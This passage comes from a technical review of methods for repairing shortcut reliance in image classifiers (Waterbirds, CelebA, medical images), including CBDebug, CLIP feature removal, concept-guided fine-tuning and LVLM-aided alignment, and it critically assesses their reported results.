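To find the weights, CBDebug pairs each image's scores with its true class, makes a second copy of the data in which the classes are randomly shuffled, and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the image's weight is

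$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\approx\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)} ,$$

where $y$ is the class and $c$ the scores for the flagged concepts. A waterbird with a low score for "lake" is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled data, so it gets a large weight. The method works directly with continuous scores for several concepts, whereas group DRO would need to sort the images into groups first.

The table compares the average weights for one user's flags on Waterbirds with the weights that would make class and background fully independent.

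| Group | Training images | Weight for independence | Average weight from CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

Because the concept scores are imperfect labels, the weights only partly remove the correlation between class and background. They reduce the odds ratio from 359 to about 12, while ASR would leave it at 197 even on the generous estimate used earlier.

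A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the images with small weights. For a post-hoc model, it blends 75% of the training image with 25% of a picture of a flagged concept, taken from DISC's collection. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on water, but it would probably leave a photo of a waterbird on land unchanged. The model then trains on the altered and weighted images.

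### Tests with real users

Six computer science graduate students each used CBDebug to flag concepts in two kinds of bottleneck model, post-hoc models and PIP-Net, on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Concepts in post-hoc models are expressed in words. PIP-Net learns its concepts as patches of training images, and the students saw the ten patches that best matched each concept. The table shows worst-group and average accuracy. All values except those for the original models are averages over the six students' sessions.

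| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 / 92.3 | 52.4 / 80.9 | 25.8 / 63.5 | 84.5 / 92.9 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 / 92.6 | 55.0 / 81.4 | 13.9 / 61.2 | 73.9 / 89.0 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 / 92.4 | 53.3 / 81.2 | 33.2 / 66.9 | 84.4 / 93.1 |
| Weights only | 74.2 / 93.2 | 56.1 / 81.8 | 55.6 / 80.0 | 87.3 / 93.1 |
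| Altered images only | 75.5 / 92.4 | 55.6 / 82.2 | 25.9 / 64.5 | 86.3 / 92.6 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 / 93.7 | 57.3 / 82.3 | 51.9 / 73.6 | 89.3 / 93.4 |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc models much worse. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* suggests this is because the post-hoc models use only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so each deletion removes a larger part of the model.

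CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases and never lowered average accuracy. Its largest gain, 26 points, raised a very poor model from 25.8% to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The standard deviation across sessions was 16 points, and using the weights alone gave a slightly better result. The 7.5-point gain for PIP-Net on Waterbirds is more convincing because the original model was reasonably good and the results varied less.

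The students often disagreed about the post-hoc models' concepts. Two students who saw the same model agreed on 51% of the concepts for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net. Somewhat surprisingly, they agreed more about PIP-Net's image patches than about the post-hoc models' words. A colour or texture could belong to the bird or the background, though "beach" is clearly not part of a bird.

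GPT-3.5 can also do the flagging. With its flags, CBDebug raised the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy to 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, a larger gain than the 26 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The repaired CelebA model's five most important concepts for dark hair were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". These may not reveal a person's gender, but a user could hardly accept concepts like "granite" as evidence for dark hair.

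The comparison with retraining methods is limited. On PIP-Net, CBDebug scored 79.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 71.7% for JTT and 75.4% for Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images on which a deliberately biased network does poorly. But JTT and Learning from Failure were both tuned on average accuracy to avoid using group labels. JTT is normally tuned with group labels, and it gained 23 points in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The CBDebug paper includes no test against group DRO or last-layer retraining on the same models.

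CBDebug also treats a flagged concept as misleading for every class, whereas RR-ClArC can apply its penalty to a single class.

### Removing the background from CLIP's features

The methods so far change a classifier through training, but CLIP can classify Waterbirds images without training on that dataset, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image's vector with the vectors for "a landbird" and "a waterbird" and picks the closer one. It can still associate waterbirds with water because of the photographs and captions it learned from.

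Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, correct this by removing the background from the image vectors. They put the vectors of all images into a matrix $A$, with one row per image, and approximate it by a singular value decomposition:

$$A\approx UDV^{\top}=(UDR)(VR)^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are 50 perpendicular directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, and the rows of $UD$ show how strongly each image points in these directions. The second equality holds for any rotation $R$, because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. Rotating the directions doesn't change the approximation, so Zhao and colleagues can choose a rotation that makes the directions easier to interpret.

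The method uses Varimax, a rotation from classical statistics that pushes each score towards either zero or a large value. Suppose two images have the scores (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so each mixes both directions. After a 45-degree rotation, their scores are (1, 0) and (0, −1), and each image has a nonzero score on only one direction. On ordinary photographs, the rotated directions matched clearer themes, such as butterflies feeding on flowers, while unrotated ones mixed furniture with animals.

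To find the background directions, Zhao and colleagues write sentences that combine different birds with different backgrounds. They treat a direction as a background direction if the sentences that best match it share a background but name different birds. They then set the scores of these directions to zero in every image and rebuild the image vectors from the remaining directions.

This resembles P-ClArC but replaces the background with a different value. In the toy example with weights (1, 3), P-ClArC failed because it set the background to −1. Setting it to zero gives waterbirds a logit of 2 and landbirds −2, so the model classifies all four groups correctly. This works because zero is exactly halfway between water and land in the example, which may not be true in a real model.

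| CLIP image vectors | Waterbirds: worst / average | CelebA: worst / average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1 / 84.8 | 74.2 / 81.2 |
| Rebuilt from all directions | 39.0 / 85.5 | 74.9 / 78.1 |
| Rebuilt without the shortcut | 60.7 / 89.6 | 75.1 / 82.6 |

The middle row is a control, which shows that the 22.6-point gain on Waterbirds comes almost entirely from removing the background rather than compressing the vectors. On CelebA, removal added only 0.2 points to worst-group accuracy beyond compression. The shortcut in this version of CelebA is eyeglasses rather than gender, so these results aren't comparable with those of other methods on CelebA.

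Zhao and colleagues also tested wildlife photographs from camera traps, where the location is the shortcut. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%, but the model may be naming a common class more often rather than recognising animals better. Averaged over the 182 classes, it correctly classified only 0.6% of each class's images. A model that gave the same answer for every image would average 1/182, or about 0.5%.

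None of this shows that the same removal would repair a trained classifier. Training on Waterbirds specifically pushes the final layer to use the background, whereas zero-shot CLIP has only the associations from its pretraining. Vitry and colleagues' gain of up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds is more relevant to trained classifiers because it comes from one.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each repair, alongside the accuracy of the best retraining method in the same paper. The results for both versions of CBDebug are those with human users.

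| Method | What it changes | What the user supplies | Backbone | Before → after | Best retraining method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | training images | categories of concept; group labels on Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 63.7 → 88.7 | group DRO, 90.6 |
| LADDER | final layer | captions, which a model can write; held-out images with class labels | ResNet-50 | 69.1 → 91.4 | last-layer retraining, 88.2 |
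| CBDebug, PIP-Net | training images and weights, whole network | flags for misleading concepts | ConvNeXt-tiny | 71.9 → 79.4 | Learning from Failure, 75.4 |
| CBDebug, post-hoc | training images and weights, final layer | flags for misleading concepts | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.8 → 51.9 | not tested |
| Removal from CLIP vectors | features | sentences naming birds and backgrounds | CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 38.1 → 60.7 | not tested |

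The final accuracies in different rows are hard to compare. DISC and LADDER both start from a ResNet-50, but their baselines differ by more than five points, and the other rows use different kinds of model. Zhao and colleagues also list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, which is the size of its skewed training set, while the usual test set has 5,794 images with balanced backgrounds.

The MetaShift results, 73.5% for DISC and 89.3% for CBDebug's post-hoc model, are even less comparable because they come from different versions of the dataset. DISC's version has 1,123 training pictures and a test setting that never occurs in training, while CBDebug's has 2,738 training pictures divided into indoor and outdoor scenes.

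Comparisons within a paper are safer. On Waterbirds, DISC is 1.9 points behind group DRO, and LADDER is 3.2 points ahead of a version of last-layer retraining that did unusually badly. Concepts have therefore not clearly beaten group labels on this dataset where both were available. Their main advantage is that they can replace the labels, and LADDER shows that this is possible without losing much accuracy.

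## Tests on unfamiliar images and in medicine

Waterbirds and similar benchmarks can only measure reliance on a shortcut that someone has already identified. Researchers can also test a repaired classifier on images unlike its training data, such as photographs taken from odd angles or scans from another hospital. Shortcuts from the training data often don't work on these images, so a model that relies on one should do badly even if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

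An improvement on such pictures is closer to what users need, but its cause is harder to identify because a new collection can differ from the old one in background, viewpoint, lighting and camera at once, and a repair may help with any of these. In most of the medical tests below, researchers compromised by using real scans or photographs but adding an artifact or controlling how often one appeared.

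### Pulling relevance maps towards concepts

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* presents a method, CFT, that fine-tunes a classifier so that its relevance maps concentrate on concepts. GPT-4o-mini lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text describes, then searches the pictures for these concepts. CFT drops any concept that GroundedSAM finds in fewer than 15% of a class's sample pictures, which leaves 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The outlines of all the concepts in a training picture together form a mask $S$.

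The relevance map gives each patch $p$ of the picture a value $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1, by tracing the class score back through the network. Two losses compare the map with the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{background}}=-\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p).$$

The concept loss raises relevance inside the mask, and the background loss lowers it everywhere else ($\bar S$). A beak patch with a relevance of 0.2 adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the concept loss, and a water patch with a relevance of 0.6 adds −ln(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.92 to the background loss. If the relevances change to 0.8 and 0.1, these terms fall to 0.22 and 0.11.

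A classification loss keeps the model from changing its answers too much. It is ordinary cross-entropy, except that it treats the model's own prediction as the correct label. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.8\,\bigl(0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}+1.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{background}}\bigr)+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} .$$

Fine-tuning needs only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The other 500 classes serve to test whether the effect carries over.

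The researchers tested CFT on five sets of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard ImageNet models get wrong, and ObjectNet varies the background, viewpoint and pose of objects. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. SI-Score artificially moves, rotates and resizes objects. To test whether the concepts matter, the researchers also fine-tuned with masks of the whole object. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ViT-B, a vision transformer.

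| Test pictures | Original | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary test) | 81.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| SI-Score, location | 33.4 | 38.1 | 38.6 |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

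These gains are much larger than the few tenths of a point that ASR added on ordinary ImageNet pictures. But plain object masks account for most of the gains, about 80% on ImageNet-A and over 90% on ObjectNet. The concepts matter more clearly on ordinary pictures, where object masks lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and concept masks raised it by 1.0.

Even the two-point lead on ImageNet-A is uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same network and starting accuracy, CFT reached only 24.1%, no better than the object masks.

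### Strengthening or suppressing, again

That other experiment removed one loss at a time, which helps to separate strengthening a concept from suppressing everything else:

| Test pictures | Original | All losses | Without concept loss | Without background loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 16.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 19.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 36.3 | 34.4 | 35.1 |
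| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |

On ImageNet-A, the concept loss adds nothing, so the whole gain comes from making the model less sensitive to what lies outside the mask. On ObjectNet, either loss alone gives almost the full gain. The concept loss matters more for art and sketches, which often have plain backgrounds, with little outside the mask for the model to ignore. The differences on sketches are small enough to be due to chance, since results there varied by about 0.7 points between runs in the paper's main experiment.

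Accuracy also rose for classes that had no pictures in the fine-tuning set. Averaged over four networks, the gain on ImageNet-A was 8.0 points for these classes and 7.3 points for the classes used in fine-tuning. On ObjectNet, the gains were 6.5 and 6.1 points. Fine-tuning included no concepts for the unused classes, so the model must have learned something more general, probably to pay less attention to an object's surroundings. On ImageNet-R, the unused classes gained only 2.5 points, compared with 4.5 for the others, so class-specific concepts may have helped there.

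CFT could also strengthen some shortcuts. The paper treats certain surroundings as legitimate evidence, such as water for ducks. If GPT-4o-mini lists water as a concept for a waterbird, the mask will include the lake, and fine-tuning will tie the class more closely to it. The researchers checked how well the concepts overlap with the object, but every concept that appeared often enough passed.

Huang and colleagues didn't report ASR results on any of these collections. They had already corrected nine ImageNet classifiers, so testing them on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet would have required no further training.

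### From class descriptions to corrections

General language models may not know the right concepts in specialised fields such as medical imaging, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* recommends lists written by experts for these cases. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, let an expert describe each class once, then use GPT-4o to turn the description into corrections for individual pictures. For malignant skin lesions, the description mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several distinct colours. Their method, LVLM-VA, has four steps:

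1. Select the training pictures on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts make a prediction easy.
2. Compute a relevance map for each picture and divide the regions that support the class into clusters, seven in the medical tests.
3. Show GPT-4o the picture, the clusters and the class description. It describes what each cluster covers, and a second prompt turns this into a verdict of "relevant" or "not relevant".
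4. Fine-tune the classifier with its usual loss and a penalty on the irrelevant clusters.

The penalty for a picture $x$ with pixels $x_i$ is

$$\lambda\sum_i\Bigl(A_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log p_k(x)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 for a pixel in an irrelevant cluster and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The derivative measures how much the model's output would change if the pixel changed slightly, so the penalty makes the model less sensitive to these regions.

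The prompts give GPT-4o the name of the artifact as well as the class description: coloured bandages beside skin lesions, the letters L and R on knee X-rays, or grey squares beside handwritten digits. Someone therefore has to know what the artifact is, as with the methods that suppress an artifact's direction, but nobody has to label which images contain it.

On the digits, accuracy increased with the strength of the penalty and came close to the accuracy achieved with perfect hand-made masks. When the penalty was too strong, accuracy collapsed because the classification loss had little effect on training.

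The medical tests are harder. In the skin training set, half of the 1,800 benign lesions are pictured with a coloured bandage, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones are. For the knee test, the researchers added letter tags to the images of half of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In the test sets, the bandages and tags appear equally often in both classes. The table shows the accuracy for the worst group and the average over the four groups, in per cent.

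| Method | Knee: worst / average | Skin: worst / average |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.0 / 58.8 | 23.0 / 74.0 |
| LVLM-VA | 19.1 / 59.5 | 44.6 / 74.9 |
| Training on equal-sized groups | 34.6 / 48.7 | 50.9 / 63.8 |
| JTT | 4.7 / 56.9 | 31.0 / 72.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2.6 / 57.1 | 17.7 / 68.7 |

LVLM-VA clearly improved accuracy on the worst groups without reducing average accuracy. But on those groups, the corrected models are still less accurate than random guessing, which would score 50% because both tasks have two classes. The corrected knee model misclassifies about four out of five images of arthritic knees that contain a tag.

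Training on equal-sized groups did better on the worst group, but its average accuracy fell by 10 points on both datasets. A lack of data could explain the drop on the skin images, because if the method cut every skin group to the size of the smallest, it had only 40 of the 3,600 pictures left.

Last-layer retraining, so successful on Waterbirds, didn't help at all, perhaps because the backbone lacked good features for these medical tasks.

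An experiment with different language models supports the idea that the corrections themselves cause the improvement. On the knee X-rays, GPT-4o-mini recognised 42% of the clusters that contained the artifact, GPT-4o 87% and GPT-5 all of them. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9, 16 and 20 points respectively. If the gain came only from further training, it shouldn't depend on the quality of the language model's verdicts.

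### Language guidance during training

A language model can also influence a classifier's initial training on the task. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this without captions for individual images.

In explicit guidance, a frozen language model turns the description of each class $y$ into a vector $e_y$. Training then adds a loss that compares similarities between pictures with similarities between descriptions:

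$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\cos\bigl(f(x_i),f(x_j)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(e_{y_i},e_{y_j}\bigr)\Bigr)^2 .$$

If two classes have similar descriptions, their pictures should have similar features. Implicit guidance, which uses no descriptions, inserts a frozen part of a language model between the backbone and the final layer, with a trainable layer on each side to match the dimensions.

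In their version of CelebA, the task is to recognise gender and the shortcut is hair colour, which reverses the usual benchmark. Most women in the training data are blond and most men are not. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the groups that contradict the shortcut.

| Group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not blond | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
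| Blond men | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |

The gains on CelebA are large, but on Waterbirds the best model still correctly classifies only about 20% of waterbirds on land. In Kirichenko and colleagues' test, last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from about 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to about 93%. Comparing the two results is unfair to language guidance, because Gowda and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 started at 12.5%. Gowda and colleagues didn't include a retraining method in their comparison, so it remains unclear whether guidance during training can replace retraining afterward.

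Most of the improvement on CelebA also probably doesn't come from the meaning of the descriptions. With two classes, the target similarity is 1 for two pictures of the same class and one fixed number for two pictures of different classes. The descriptions can affect only that number, so they can't teach the model that hair colour is irrelevant. The loss does push all pictures of men towards the same features, whatever their hair colour, and this could weaken the shortcut without the help of language.

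The ablations fit this explanation. Explicit guidance raised overall accuracy on CelebA from 61.3% to 72.1%, and guidance with shuffled descriptions raised it to 68.9%, about 70% of that gain. With two classes, swapping the descriptions would not change the target. Shuffling does change the target with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and there it lowered accuracy below that of ordinary training.

Implicit guidance has a similar problem. It reached 75.9% on CelebA, but 70.9% with the language model's weights shuffled. The inserted block receives each picture as a single vector, so its attention mechanism has only one item to attend to and cannot favor one region of the picture over another. Gowda and colleagues' description of the block as a kind of attention filter that picks out meaningful features therefore doesn't fit well, though the block can still transform the features in a useful way.

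### A concept vector for diabetic retinopathy

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept vector during training to strengthen medically relevant evidence. The task is to tell healthy retinas from those with diabetic retinopathy, and the concept is a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel.

Real pictures of microaneurysms often show other signs of disease, which could contaminate the vector. The researchers therefore make 128 pairs of examples and counterexamples. For the examples, they cut microaneurysms out of annotated pictures and paste them onto healthy retinas. For the counterexamples, they paste patches of healthy tissue instead. Both sets have the same signs of editing, so the microaneurysms should be the main difference between them.

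One version of the method adds a loss that measures how far an image's features in a chosen layer are from the space spanned by the concept vectors. For a single concept, this loss is

$$1-\frac{|v_C\cdot f(x)|}{\lVert v_C\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}=1-|a_C(x)| .$$

ASR uses the activation value $a_C(x)$ only to weight images, while this loss directly rewards values of large magnitude. Because the loss takes the absolute value, it can be low for healthy retinas if their representations point away from the concept. The loss shrinks the parts of a representation perpendicular to the concept vector relative to the part along it, which can weaken a shortcut but also other signs of disease.

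Corbetta and colleagues tested the method on retinal images with artificial markers that indicated one class in training and the opposite class in testing. When they chose the settings on validation images marked as in training, the method hardly helped, because the best-scoring settings let the model use the markers. The method was much more robust with settings from an earlier experiment on simple shapes. Any correction tuned by ordinary accuracy, including ASR, could have the same problem.

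They also tested models without artificial markers on five retinopathy datasets from other sources. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) in per cent. The post-hoc bottleneck model here has an extra component that recovers information its concepts miss.

| Model | Original dataset | Average of five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 57.2 |
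| With concept loss | 94.7 | 58.3 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck model | 96.4 | 59.8 |
| Bottleneck model with concept loss | 95.2 | 61.2 |

The ordinary model loses almost 40 points on new data, and the concept loss recovers about one point. Corbetta and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant, but it is too small to make the classifier useful elsewhere. This test can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from shortcuts and how much comes from other differences between the datasets, such as cameras, patients and how doctors graded the pictures.

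### Filtering skin-lesion pictures

Another approach is to find a shortcut by describing the pictures, then remove the affected pictures. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trains a vision-language model to write better descriptions. The model writes 16 candidates for each picture, and CLIP scores how much better each one fits that picture than other pictures. The model then learns to favour higher-scoring candidates. Training requires no labels and used only photographs of nature. On the skin-lesion collection ISIC, the trained model produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it was given no information about the coloured patches beside benign lesions.

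Xiang and colleagues classified lesions by comparing CLIP's vector for each picture with a list of these concepts and fitting a linear classifier, or probe, to the similarities. To reduce the shortcut, they chose the ten groups of concepts that best identified pictures from a series of benign lesions with patches, removed the 6,463 training pictures that matched these concepts, and retrained the probe.

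They then inserted patches into malignant test pictures that the probe had classified correctly. The patches made the probe misclassify 74.9% of these pictures before filtering and 59.9% after. Mistaking a cancer for something harmless because of a patch is the dangerous mistake, and Yang and colleagues' skin-lesion test left it out.

The result is useful but leaves most of the problem in place. Part of the reason may be that the filter missed some pictures. About 95.5% of the removed pictures had a patch, and the filter found 83.4% of all such pictures, so roughly 1,200 remained:

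$$\frac{6463\times0.955}{0.834}-6463\times0.955\approx1{,}230 .$$

All of these are benign, so a patch could still tell the probe that a lesion was harmless.

The improvement may also be due to a change in class balance. Almost all the removed pictures were benign, so malignant lesions made up a larger share of the remaining training data. This alone could make the probe classify more pictures as malignant, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign pictures without patches would test this, but Xiang and colleagues don't report such a control. They also used group labels to choose which concepts to filter by, so their method doesn't find and remove the shortcut fully automatically.

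Koebler, Corbetta, Xiang and their colleagues all tested on archived images. None of the three papers reports how a corrected model performed in clinical use, where a new scanner or a different kind of label could introduce a shortcut that the correction did not address.

### Relevance maps as evidence

Many of these papers include relevance maps that concentrate more on the object after a correction, as in Huang and colleagues' tiger cat example. These maps are encouraging, but a map can improve even if the classifier relies on the shortcut as much as before.

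In the waterbird example with weights (1, 3), an image of a waterbird on water gets 2 of its logit from the bird and 3 from the water, so 40% of the relevance falls on the bird. If a correction raises the weight on the bird from 1 to 4, the contributions become 8 and 3, and the bird's share rises to 73%. The relevance map looks much better, and the model now recognises waterbirds on land. But replacing the water with land still lowers the logit by 6, as before. If the bird is less visible, this drop could again change the prediction.

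Relevance maps are even weaker evidence when a method trains on them directly. CFT increased the overlap between the maps and human-drawn outlines of objects for all four networks. For ViT-B, the share of pixels on which they agreed rose from 72.2% to 80.3%. But *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning without a loss to preserve the predictions produces maps that closely match the outlines but severely reduces accuracy. A network can learn to produce the right map without getting better at recognising the object, so the accuracy gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are better evidence for CFT than its maps.

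A map also shows only where the evidence is. If the relevance falls on a bird's body, the model may be using the shape of its wings, its colour or a watermark printed across it. This limitation matters most when the shortcut is on the object itself, such as the colour of a handwritten digit.

People can easily read too much into an improved map. Koebler and colleagues showed maps from before and after their correction to 18 people with a background in data science. The participants found that the later maps matched their expectations better in 86% of cases. But all the questions were about the skin and knee models, whose worst-group accuracy was still below 50% after the correction.

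A more direct test is to change the suspicious region and see whether the prediction changes, as Xiang and colleagues did by inserting patches. For CFT, one could replace the backgrounds of ordinary ImageNet pictures and compare how many predictions change as a result in the model before and after fine-tuning.
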